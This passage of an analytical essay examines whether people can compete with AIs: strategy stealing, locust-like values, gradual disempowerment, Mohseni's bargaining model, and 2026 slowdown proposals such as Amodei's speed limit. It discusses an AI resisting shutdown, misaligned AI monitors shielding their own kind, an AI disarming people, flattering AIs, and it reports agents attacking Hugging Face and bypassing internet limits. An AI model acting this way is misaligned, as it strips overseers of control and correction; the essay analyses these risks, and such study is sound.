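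### Plans that people cannot follow

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* uses hedge funds to illustrate two problems that people would have with an AI's strategies. A fund can fail to match a competitor because it doesn't know what the competitor is doing, or because it knows but lacks the staff to do it. A detailed enough copy of the strategy can solve both problems. For example, a fund without engineers could still run a competitor's trading program if it had the code and the data. A very able fund might not need the details, because its staff could work out an equally good strategy themselves. A fund that can neither copy the strategy nor work out its own falls further behind every year, as the gardeners do in the growth model.

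In the discussion under Christiano's essay, the computer engineer Wei Dai argues that people would have both problems. Christiano wants AI to be corrigible, meaning roughly that it lets people correct it and helps them stay in control. Such an AI respects what its user wants in the near term and leaves her ultimate aims to her. But users make mistakes, and an AI that goes along with them will do worse than one that pursues a goal directly and plans decades ahead. An unaligned AI could also exploit the mistakes of other AIs' users. One common mistake is failing to understand a subtle plan, which prevents people from using it for their own ends.

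Christiano replies that the user's instructions can be very broad. She can tell her AI to make money and keep her in control of the profits, or to gain influence that she can use later. She doesn't have to choose a strategy for it, such as starting a car company because she has heard that they are profitable. Her AI can also search for good strategies with the same methods a rival uses, so it doesn't have to watch the rival and imitate it.

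Wei Dai still objected that an AI that leaves the final goal to its user can't work backwards from that goal to a plan, as an AI that wants paperclips can. Christiano answered that it could look for plans that would serve many different goals, even if it knew nothing about its user. But the strategy-stealing assumption is that such plans are nearly as good as the rival's, so his answer restates what needs to be shown.

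A user may not see the value of the resources her rivals are gathering. Christiano said that if she still expects them to be more useful than what her AI is gathering, then by her own standards her AI should do as her rivals do. Wei Dai compared this to playing chess against a far stronger program. A player may know that her opponent is taking better positions, but she can have a good chance of winning only if she gives up playing the game herself and lets her own program choose every move, with winning as its only aim.

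Much of the disagreement depends on whether people must understand an AI's plan or only be able to evaluate it. Wei Dai and another commenter, riceissa, discuss this distinction. Suppose an investor's AI proposes buying a disused port. She understands the plan if she can grasp why the port will matter, perhaps after a week of explanations. To evaluate it, she needs only a procedure that produces a reliable score. Other AIs might check the forecasts, search for hidden risks and argue against the purchase, while she answers small questions. She could then have good reason to approve the plan without knowing why the port will matter.

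An AI that acted only on plans its user understood could not use a superhuman strategy, so Wei Dai guessed that Christiano had evaluation in mind. Christiano said that he didn't use the two terms this way, but he described a setup in which users wouldn't need to understand their AI's plans. The AI that people used would learn from a more capable AI, whose judgement of what was worth acquiring would reflect everything that unaligned AIs knew about it. The investor would only have to want her AI to gather useful resources, without knowing which ones were useful.

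This would keep her competitive only if the scoring procedure is reliable. Chess players already accept moves they can't explain, but they learn within hours whether the moves were good. A plan to gain influence over forty years gives no such feedback, and the AIs that check it might make the same errors as the AI that proposed it. The software reviewers who approved changes without comment could have read any one of them, but someone who can only evaluate plans has no other way to check them if the evaluation goes wrong.

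The off switch raises a similar difficulty. Christiano's AI would serve what its user would want on reflection, which may differ from what she says today. Wei Dai points out that such an AI might resist being switched off if it believed, rightly or wrongly, that on reflection she would want it to keep running. Christiano agrees that people may want the switch to work in every case, as a safeguard, even when they would on reflection leave the AI on. They would then have to accept some mistaken shutdowns, while an unaligned rival would have no reason to stop.

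### A game where copying does not help

Even people who could understand and carry out every strategy might lose to someone more willing to risk disaster. Wei Dai constructed a small game that shows how. Two players, A and B, compete for a prize that at most one of them can win, and they value the outcomes differently:

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
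| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

Player A wants to win but thinks a victory for player B is much better than both losing, while B cares only about winning. A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both lose. Surrendering lets B win. If A passes, B gets the same three options with the roles reversed. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

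A first has to work out what B would do. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing, so B would press. If A passes, A therefore has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 2, which makes passing worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders and B wins without pressing the button.

A could have pressed the same button. If A had cared as little about B's victory as B cares about A's, it would have gained nothing by surrendering, so it would have pressed the button and had a 60% chance of winning. A loses because it prefers a rival's victory to a large risk of ruin. A cautious government might be in this position if it were racing a reckless one to build a technology that could destroy them both.

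Taylor's argument doesn't apply here because the total is not fixed. The two values add up to 3 if A wins, 5 if B wins and 0 if both lose. The total is arguably much closer to fixed in a contest over the long-run future, if the rivals only divide the stars between them. The stars will be there whoever gets them, and Christiano notes that human decisions may change the date of space colonisation by decades, while astronomical events take far longer. But Taylor's argument still fails if a war could destroy much of what the rivals want to divide, because whoever minds the destruction least can demand the most.

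### Rivals that want only to grow

Carlsmith worries most about locust-like values. A utilitarian who wants happiness can compete in the same way as an AI that wants paperclips. Both want resources left over, so both have a reason to agree not to waste them. A locust wants to burn the resources, so it has no interest in such an agreement.

A simple model shows how much this could waste. Suppose two AIs each own half of one galaxy and race for a second. Each can burn some of what it owns to go faster, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to what they burned. If both want galaxies in order to use them, then without an agreement each does best by burning a quarter of a galaxy, and each ends up with three quarters of one. If they agreed to burn almost nothing, each would end up with nearly a whole galaxy.

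Now suppose one of them is a locust and burns its entire half. The other AI does best by burning about 0.21 of a galaxy, which gets it 29% of the second galaxy and leaves it with 0.29 of the first, or 0.59 in total after rounding. If it burned everything too, it would get half of the second galaxy but keep none of the first, for a total of only 0.5. Both AIs can use the locust's strategy, but it suits only the locust. In a race for a third galaxy, the locust would start with 0.71 of a galaxy to burn and the other AI with 0.59.

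In the model, burning twice as much wins twice as much relative to a rival, but this assumption may be quite wrong. As a spacecraft nears the speed of light, even a huge amount of extra energy makes it only slightly faster. If a small part of a galaxy's energy were enough to send probes everywhere at almost that speed, a locust would gain little by burning the rest. It might instead gain by sending more ships or by attacking what others had already settled.

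Attack would be less of a danger if defence is easier than attack in space. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the probability of this at perhaps 80%, and therefore expects that leaving locusts unrestrained would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. This is a guess about technology that nobody has built, and Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about wars in space. The commenter agrees that people would need serious precautions if defence were too weak, and also mentions vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that might let someone with few resources destroy everything unless policing were effective everywhere.

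A future full of locusts might not be worthless, because the locusts might be conscious. Carlsmith points out that they would have to be intelligent to build spaceships and outwit their rivals. If any sufficiently sophisticated mind that can model itself is conscious, they would be too. He still thinks a world of unlimited competition could easily be so bad that nobody should simply allow it.

### Strategies that people would refuse to use

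Less exotic rivals could also have advantages that decent people would not want to copy. An AI that wants paperclips may be willing to lie and steal. The most effective strategy might involve widespread suffering or a tyrannical government, and someone who cares about preventing these would lose part of what she was competing for by using it. Carlsmith does not find the success of liberal societies very reassuring, because about a century of evidence covers only a small part of the possible political strategies.

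Wei Dai suggests that an unaligned AI might choose a cruel strategy so that its rivals could not bring themselves to copy it. Christiano is not sure this is possible. The cruel strategy would have to be better than the decent ones, or at least not much worse, since the AI gains nothing by handicapping itself as much as its rivals.

Carelessness may be an advantage even when it is a mistake. Carlsmith imagines an agent that never asks whether its plan would cause suffering. It would have been appalled if it had thought about this, but not stopping to think puts it ahead of rivals who did. In an early race to launch space probes, people who first wanted to decide what to do with the stars would arrive later than those who launched right away.

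Most moral scruples probably rule out only some of the good strategies. The investor whose AI won't lie can still buy ports, hire engineers and build better products. As long as many strategies work about equally well, she loses little by giving up the dishonest ones. Scruples become a serious disadvantage only when one ruthless strategy is far better than all the others, as might happen in a war.

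### Keeping successors faithful

Gaining influence to use later also assumes that whoever eventually uses it will still share the original aims. An AI that competes for a long time will redesign itself or build successors many times, and each new version might have slightly different aims. It can check each version before trusting it, but checking takes time. Carlsmith briefly mentions agents who care less about such drift and therefore avoid the effort of preventing it.

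Suppose two AIs each take 30 days to build a successor, and each successor doubles its owner's resources. One AI spends another three days checking that each successor has the right values. In 1,320 days it completes 40 doublings, roughly a trillionfold increase, while the less careful AI completes 44 and grows 16 times as much. If the careful AI started with 99% of all resources, its share would fall to about 86%. Unlike gardening, these checks can't wait until growth is over, because a single failed check could direct all later growth toward the wrong goals.

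People and countries face smaller versions of this problem. Some people give to charity while young because they fear they will later stop wanting to. A devout person may avoid books that could weaken her faith, and miss whatever else they would have taught her. Countries often lost control of the colonies they founded, but some colonies became very powerful and spread the parent country's language and customs much further than a more cautious country could have.

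An AI that wants paperclips gains nothing from being careless about its successors if they don't want paperclips too. Carelessness benefits only agents that are content with almost any powerful successors. Competition would then favour fairly undemanding values, like those of Christiano's nobleman, who trusts later generations to know best. But it would not favour complete indifference, because agents whose successors resemble them leave more agents like themselves. The most successful agents would probably check their successors somewhat, but less than someone with precise and unusual aims would want.

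How much this matters depends on how hard it is to check an AI's values. Current AI systems don't have a separate component that stores their goals, which they could copy unchanged into every successor with almost no effort. Even if a system had a part labelled as its goals, keeping that part fixed would not guarantee that the system kept pursuing the same things after everything else about it had changed. An easy and reliable test of an AI's values would therefore help people compete as well as protect them.

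### When copying would be enough

People can survive several of these disadvantages if they start with a large enough majority. If rivals gain a one-time tenfold advantage, whether through cruelty, haste or a willingness to put everything into the race, people who start with 99% of resources would still have about 91%, while those who start with half would have about 9%. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Christiano's essay, agrees that people who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and were not fighting among themselves would probably keep at least that share. He is less sure how they would reach that position. He usually worries about scenarios in which people fail to solve alignment and deploy unaligned AI anyway, where he would expect the AIs to end up with most of the resources.

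People would also have to use their majority well. They would need AI that is about as capable as their rivals' and that really serves them, along with procedures for judging plans they can't follow. Their goals would also have to stay the same through a long period of accumulation. Christiano adds that many people may never try. Even once researchers know how to align AI, some owners might hand their resources to an unaligned one because it seems like a good idea at the time.

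Holding a large majority of resources helps less against threats, surprise attacks and locusts. An AI with 1% of resources that could secretly prepare a plague might use it to win everything. People could not respond by copying the plague, and they could not strike first at an opponent they did not know existed. Christiano expects the majority to rely here on stopping the minority instead of copying it, which would require people to detect the danger in time and act together.

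## Can people fall behind and still have their values count?

Copying an AI's strategies works best for people who hold most of the world's resources and act together. Some writers think people could do well without either advantage, because they don't need to keep up. A retired teacher could not run her city's power grid or hospitals, but she can still collect her pension, vote and tend her garden. Perhaps people could live in a similar way among far more capable AIs, protected by their own usefulness, the law or the AIs' goodwill.

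The teacher's values count in her own life as long as she can keep her garden, and they count more widely if her vote still affects what the city does. Some kinds of protection would let her keep the garden without ensuring that her vote has any effect.

### Staying useful

The economics writer Noah Smith makes the best-known case that people will still be needed. His *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) relies on comparative advantage, the principle that it can make sense to buy something from a worse producer if the better one has more valuable things to do. The IC² Institute's *Will AI Really Replace Our Jobs?* quotes him as accepting that AI may become better than people at every conceivable task. Even then, he thinks it possible, perhaps even likely, that the vast majority of people would have well-paid jobs. When he republished the piece two years later, he complained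 that most readers had taken this for a firm prediction.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can either do drug research worth $500 or edit ten letters, while a person can edit one letter. Each letter the AI edits costs $50 in lost research, so a company gains by paying a person anything under $50 to edit a letter, even though the AI is ten times as fast.

But the $50 depends on AI time being scarce. If companies build chips until another hour of AI time adds only $5 worth of research, a letter costs 50 cents of AI time, and nobody will pay a person more than 50 cents an hour to edit one. *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that the theory of comparative advantage doesn't predict wages, the number of jobs or who gains. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that people still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. According to Aydin Mohseni in *Human-AI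 Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Smith himself allows for an exception if energy can be turned into computing, because starving people to make more AI could then be profitable.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, quoted by Mohseni, writes that when AI complements people, they "retain bargaining power in labor markets and in political decision-making". That is a good reason to want such AI, but it doesn't mean companies will keep building it once they can do without human partners.

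### Demand for human-made work

People might also stay needed because customers want some things to come from a person. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued that people have a lasting advantage over AI because people care about other people. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, tested one version of this idea in a small market for computer games.

In the first study, 296 Americans each designed three games by sending instructions to an AI coding agent. They started with a plain black-and-white game, such as falling blocks, and had three rounds to improve it. Another AI designed the competing games by giving the same agent a single instruction, and it could not test or revise the result. Buyers then tried the new game and the plain one, and said how much they would pay, up to a dollar, to play the new one instead of the plain one for at least a minute. In later studies,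 180 people with jobs in creative industries designed more games, and 549 new buyers valued games of all three kinds.

Buyers in the first study offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for games people had designed. They rated the professionals' games above the amateurs' but offered less for them than for the AI's. The professionals had expected to beat the AI by 17 cents.

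Telling buyers whether a human or an AI had designed a game made no detectable difference. Across the studies, the AI's lead was 6.0 cents among buyers who knew and 6.8 cents among those who didn't. The uninformed buyers could not tell the games apart. They put the chance of a human designer at 59% for the AI's games and 58% for the human-designed ones. Telling buyers that the money would go to the human designers didn't help those designers either.

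These results count against the hope that customers will pay extra for human direction. But every "human" game came from a stranger working with an AI, so the experiment did not test demand for things that people make by themselves. A minute of casual play is also very different from a funeral speech or a nurse's company. Conlon and Schwardmann cite earlier studies showing that people value goods more when they can see the human effort in them, including one that found people prefer human labour more strongly when goods have symbolic meaning. They also acknowledge that buyers might care more if they knew the maker, and are unsure whether their results extend to markets such as music and books, where a few stars dominate.

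The designers valued the work as well as the money. About 81% were at least moderately proud of their games, and watching the AI design one made them slightly less proud of the next game they designed. Conlon and Schwardmann note that if AI took over this work, economic statistics would reflect the better games but not what the designers had lost. The designers could still design games as a hobby, but they would need another income.

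### Living on property

In 2009 Hanson argued that a law accepted by both people and AIs matters most, since people could then live on retirement income from what they own. Their income could grow even as their share of the economy shrank. If that share fell from 100% to 1% while world output grew a thousandfold, they would have ten times as much as before.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* develops the economic side of this argument. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AIs do earn wages, competition from new copies may push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. It concedes that only a small fraction of people own much capital. A nurse with no savings would depend on the owners' charity or on government redistribution.

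The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein would extend legal protection to the AIs too. If AIs could make contracts and own property, they and people could both gain from repeated trade, which an AI would lose by attacking people. Mohseni reports that Salib and Goldstein exclude the most capable AIs from this argument, because such AIs "may simply not need anything from humans". The exclusion matters because an AI loses nothing by ending trade with people who have nothing to offer it.

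Property law also needs someone to enforce it. Mohseni argues that if people no longer have any power over AIs, either another AI must enforce the law, and then it matters whether that AI cares about people, or the AIs must have a built-in constraint, which is a form of alignment.

A defender of Hanson could reply that AIs would need property law to deal with one another, and might not want to weaken it by robbing people. That would protect people if AIs couldn't easily treat them as a separate case. But the United States took land from Native Americans, often in breach of its own treaties, while its courts kept protecting settlers' property from other settlers.

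### What institutions needed people for

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people can rely on institutions to protect them, because institutions have served people partly out of need. They fear a process they call gradual disempowerment. People can steer an economy deliberately, for example through strikes and boycotts, but it serves them mostly because it depends on them as workers and customers. For over a century, about 60% of American output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn a living, and because somebody pays her for her own work. If AI did all this work, her wages would stop and companies would have less reason to supply her.

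Like Dafoe, Kulveit and colleagues think rulers have served their citizens partly because they needed them to be educated and supportive. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less. Citizens who pay no taxes take less part in politics, and the government can use the oil money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Even a dictator has needed police officers and soldiers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. AI could supply both the revenue and the force that rulers have needed people for.

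Cultures have so far depended on living people to spread their ideas, so communities that adopted a ruinous idea tended to fail, and the idea tended to disappear with them. Once AIs can write, spread and respond to ideas, an ideology hostile to people could flourish without human followers.

Some proposals use one institution to fix another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the government for their living while it no longer depended on their taxes. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* compares such proposals to a shell game because each is reasonable in itself but relies on an institution that is also losing its need for people.

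### Objections to gradual disempowerment

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the convincing versions of this story either require misaligned AI or leave a few people very powerful. Suppose the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the main AI companies all have truthful AI assistants. The assistants would warn them that they were losing control, and because the group is so small, its members could probably agree on how to keep it. The author guesses that a future in which alignment succeeds but everyone loses power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

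The essay also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI with the same goals could make better decisions for them. On this view, an insurance customer should prefer a fair decision that no manager understands to an unfair one that a manager can explain.

The objection about leaders seems right, but most people's values would then count only as far as the remaining few cared about them. "Successful alignment" is also ambiguous, since an AI that faithfully does what a company wants may serve the company's customers badly.

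*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes one way nearly everyone could lose power. Hundreds of companies sell AIs that don't seek power but aren't fully aligned. Customers like AIs that flatter them and play down distant risks. They come to think it acceptable for AIs to spend resources on projects of their own, even pointless ones. People who object use AI less and found fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Some change their minds to feel better about competing. The author thinks such partly aligned AI may not last long, because people would have millions of AIs working to improve alignment.

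In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out people's reactions. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Fear of AI could similarly cause mass movements or serious conflict before AI has replaced most workers. Jedlička calls such a sudden break a social singularity, and objects that existing scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that counteracts it.

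This is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Neither side has settled the empirical question of which force would be stronger. It would help to collect the figures that Kulveit and colleagues propose, such as AI's share of national output and the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems.

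### What an indifferent AI would pay

Mohseni uses a model to work out when people could stay as well off as they were before AI. People and an AI divide one unit of resources. People get a share x, and the benefit they derive from it is

1 − e^(−s × x),

where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. Extra resources help less and less as people get more of them. Before AI, people have everything and s is 1, so their benefit is about 0.63. AI raises s, perhaps by giving people better medicines and machines. They then do as well as before if s × x equals 1, so they need a share of 1/s. If s is 10, they need 10%.

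The AI wants resources for a goal of its own. Its independence, θ, is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human workers and institutions. If that is 80%, θ is 0.8. People can help only if they get enough to sustain their labour and institutions. Suppose that takes 5%.

An AI that neither cares about people nor fears them will pay at most what their help adds, which is 1 − θ. It will therefore agree to a share that leaves people better off than before only if

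θ < 1 − (the larger of 1/s and the share that sustains human labour).

With these figures, the AI gains from giving people a share only if θ is below 0.9. If θ is 0.8, the AI can give people slightly more than 10% and still gain, since it keeps nearly 90% of its full output with their help and produces only 80% without it. If θ is 0.95, the AI does better alone. Greater capability alone doesn't change this, because it raises the AI's output by the same proportion with or without people.

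Even when such a share is available, people may not get it. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power could offer them only the 5% that keeps them working. Their benefit would fall to about 0.39, but they would still accept if they would get less should negotiations fail.

Competition among AIs would push the offer up, though only towards 1 − θ, while competition among people would push it down. If several identical groups can each supply what the AI needs, each gets only what it would have if bargaining failed. People who control something the AI can't buy elsewhere, such as the supply of chips, do much better. In one of Mohseni's calculations, a group that controls such an input and makes up 5% of the population stays better off than before AI until θ passes about 0.92. Everyone else starts to need the AI's care at a much lower θ, because he assumes they have less bargaining power and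 more to lose from a conflict.

Human leverage includes what people can withhold from AI systems and the damage they can do if bargaining fails. Suppose people could destroy 15% of a fully independent AI's output. It would give them nearly 15% of its resources to prevent this. If its output grew tenfold but people could do no more damage than before, the threat would be worth only 1.5%, far below the 10% they need. The AI would also be better off if there were no people to threaten it, so it would have a reason to disarm them.

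### How much an AI would have to care

Once people have no leverage, they must rely on the AI's goodwill. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argues that an AI will replace people unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby. Russell hopes for machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but are unsure what those preferences are, because such machines would accept human control. Mohseni agrees that care is necessary and calculates how much of it people would need.

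He describes the AI's alignment by a number α from 0 to 1, the weight it gives to people's benefit as against its own goal. At 0 it cares only about its goal, and at 1 only about people. Its capability, κ, is how much of its goal it achieves with each unit of resources. If the AI is fully independent and has all the bargaining power, the alignment required for the payoff curve above is

κ / (κ + s/e).

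When s is 10, this is 0.73 for a κ of 10, 0.96 for a κ of 100 and 0.996 for a κ of 1,000. A more capable AI gives up more of its own goal for each unit of resources it leaves to people, so it has to care more about them to share. The exact figures depend on the units, but the requirement approaches 1 in any units as κ grows.

That result assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, in the sense that as its capability grows, an extra unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to it relative to that unit's value to people. If s rose as fast as κ, the requirement would stay at 0.73 in this example. Mohseni doubts that people's needs can shrink indefinitely, since people require some land, food and energy. But an AI with a limited goal might have plenty of resources left over. He accepts Matthew Barnett's argument that such an AI would have little reason to harm people who wanted only to consume.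 People who also want to be able to correct the AI would still need it to care about them, because a correction could prevent it from reaching its goal.

### Less caring competitors

Alignment also has to survive competition between AIs, since an AI that cares about people uses resources on them that a less caring AI can keep. Mohseni assumes that AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose aligned variants leave 10% of their resources to people and misaligned ones leave nothing, but monitors catch a misaligned variant half the time and take 30% of its resources. The expected penalty is then 15%, which is more than the 10% that aligned variants give up, so misaligned variants die out. If monitors caught only a quarter of them, the expected penalty would be 7.5%, and misaligned variants would spread.

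If the monitors are AIs from the same population, misaligned monitors may not report others like themselves. In the example with a 15% penalty, monitoring then works only if fewer than a third of the AIs are misaligned. Above that share, there are too few honest monitors, and the misaligned AIs take over. Penalties also have to be heavier the more generous aligned AIs are to people.

The model doesn't require a special police force, because customers also impose penalties in this sense when they abandon a bad AI, as do developers when they withdraw it. But customers must be able to recognise a bad AI, and the people in the persuasion experiments could hardly tell an accurate AI from an inaccurate one.

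Mohseni makes several important assumptions that his model does not prove. He expects AI to become more independent, bargain more effectively and have less to fear from people as it becomes more capable, while people have more to lose from a conflict. Any of these trends might stop. New kinds of work for people could keep appearing, in which case θ might never approach 1. Or an AI might get everything it wants without affecting what people have, so that people could live as before whether or not it cared about them. This seems least plausible for land and energy, which people and AIs can both use.

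If the assumptions hold, people should seek guarantees while AI still needs them. Mohseni recommends working on ways to bind AIs to future terms before that need ends. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power after advanced AI arrives are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. It also recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries so that no one group controls everything AI needs.

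### Communities that decline

Some communities already live without keeping up with new technology. The Amish, Christian communities mostly in the United States, decide locally which technologies to accept, and most do without cars and mains electricity. They number about 400,000, and their population doubles roughly every twenty years because they have large families and most of their children stay.

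The Amish depend heavily on the society around them. They sell furniture and food to outsiders and use outside hospitals, and other Americans serve in the army that defends them. Congress exempted self-employed Amish from Social Security in 1965, and in 1972 the Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to end their children's schooling after eighth grade. The Amish have a little leverage as producers and voters, but their way of life survives mainly because the majority is willing to leave them alone.

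Land could be the greatest difficulty for the Amish in an economy run by AI. A couple who own a farm can refuse to sell it to a data-centre company, however much it offers. But if they have six children who also want to farm, the family has to match what such companies will pay for more land. Expensive land has already pushed many Amish men into workshops and the building trades.

AI could also make it harder to opt out. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people may come to need an AI to take part in important areas of culture, much as they now need a lawyer to deal with the courts. An Amish school could keep teaching without AI, but the community might still need AI to understand a new tax law.

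A community can even survive without any leverage. The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, sell nothing to the outside world and drive visitors away with arrows. India could easily overpower them, but it forbids outsiders to approach. Their independence rests almost entirely on the restraint of a much stronger power, as everyone's would under an AI that no longer needed people.

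Surviving in this way doesn't necessarily bring wider influence. Kulveit and colleagues point to Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whom use modern tools to make more elaborate traditional art and share it more widely than before, yet have little power in the countries where they live. An Amish farmer who only wants his grandchildren to live as he does may be content with that. But someone who wants animals treated well everywhere can't achieve that just by treating the animals on their own farm well.

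## Can the race be slowed or limited?

Rules could change the competition over intelligence by slowing everyone down, keeping some work for people, or forbidding certain kinds of machine. Animal welfare law has changed competition between farms in a similar way. Since 2012 the European Union has banned the barest cages for laying hens, so a farmer who gives her hens more room no longer loses customers to neighbours who use those cages, although she may still lose them to farms outside the EU.

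### Whether rivals want to stop

Such rules are much easier to agree on if all the competitors would rather race less. Carlsmith therefore separates two problems that he thinks *Meditations on Moloch* treats as one. In the first, the race leaves every competitor worse off than an available alternative would. In the second, a competitor is ahead because of what it values and doesn't want to stop.

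Arms races are usually of the first kind. Suppose countries A and B each choose between a small arsenal and a large one, and the numbers show how good each outcome is for each country:

| | B keeps a small arsenal | B builds a large arsenal |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps a small arsenal | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A builds a large arsenal | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A and B each get one point more by building a large arsenal, whatever the other does. So both build, and each gets 2 points instead of the 3 it would have got if neither had built. Both would gain from a treaty if they could trust each other to keep it. Suppose inspectors have a chance q of finding a secret build-up early enough for the other country to match it. A country that cheats then expects 2q + 4(1 − q), or 4 − 2q. If q is more than one half, this is less than the 3 it gets by keeping the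 treaty, so inspections can deter cheating even if they fail to catch almost half of secret build-ups in time.

Suppose B values weapons for their own sake, much as an agent with locust-like values values growth. B gets 4 if both countries build weapons and only 1 if neither does. Better inspectors won't help, because B has no reason to sign an agreement. Carlsmith compares cooperating with such an agent to cooperating with a leopard. A can only keep B from getting the materials or prevent an agent like B from arising.

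### Burning the cosmic commons

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models where a race could lead on the largest scale, with settlers spreading from star to star. Nobody enforces property rights in empty systems, so whoever reaches one first keeps it. Each colony grows for a while and then launches ships, most of which break down or hit something on the way.

Suppose one colony waits until it can launch 1,000 ships, of which one in a hundred arrives, so it founds ten new colonies. A second colony launches 500 ships earlier and flies them faster, so only one in 250 arrives. It founds two colonies, but they reach the empty stars first. Other colonies then have reason to leave even earlier and fly even faster, until each founds only one new colony on average. Settlers who went any faster than that would die out. Colonies at the front therefore grow enormously but use nearly all of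 that growth to arrive a little sooner.

Carlsmith uses this as an example of a race that everyone would prefer to run more slowly. That may be true at first, but in Hanson's model the settlers at the front descend from those who did most to stay there, so in time they value staying ahead above almost anything else. Even those who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that leaves charcoal and ash. The descendants might therefore have no interest in a treaty that the first settlers would have welcomed.

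Limits would also become harder to enforce as the race went on. In a mailing-list reply of March 1998, Hanson wrote that property rights would slow space settlers down, but that the cost of catching anyone who slipped ahead would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. So any limits should be agreed before anyone has much of a lead. Hanson's model assumes great variety among the settlers and a very long race, and he was mostly trying to explain why astronomers see no aliens. It can't predict how soon competition on Earth might reach that stage.

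### A speed limit for AI

Slowing AI down would give people more time to change the rules before the gardeners' losses became large. It would not by itself save the gardeners, because their share depends on how much the growers grow in total, however long that takes.

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI now does a growing share of the work of building the next AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to.

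Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Governments would help them, because some such agreements raise legal problems. Democratic governments would also try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The evaluators matter for the other two steps because they could tell one company whether another was keeping its word. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

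On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law that would include a speed limit. A company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build a better one. The proposed wait is 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which Amodei says could grow.

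Suppose each new model takes 120 days to build and nobody works on the next one during the wait. A 14-day wait would then slow progress by about 10%, and a 60-day wait would slow it by a third. If AI later cut the building time to five days, a company could produce 73 generations of models a year without a wait, about 19 with a 14-day wait, and between five and six with a 60-day wait. So the rule would slow progress much more if AI started to improve itself very quickly, which is the danger Amodei has in mind. In practice the slowdown would be smaller, because people and older models can keep working during the wait.

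Every company near the frontier would have to comply, and a company could easily cheat by letting a new model help its researchers a week early. Only someone inside would notice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks AI companies have done well to let evaluators in, but have not given them the full access that employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. He also suspects that a determined company could game any risk reports the law required.

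### Who slowed down in 2026

Companies did slow down voluntarily, but mostly for weeks at a time. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models after an agent bypassed limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). But OpenAI's researchers were still using AI heavily in October, so the pause either ended quickly or left much AI work unaffected.

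Anthropic later took more specific measures. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access much like employees' since mid-October, and that Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that the company has stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones (six weeks is nearly a quarter of a six-month lead).

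Not all rivals followed Anthropic in delaying. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. But the delay does not seem to have alarmed Anthropic's investors. Parekh (2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the November announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of what the delay will cost.

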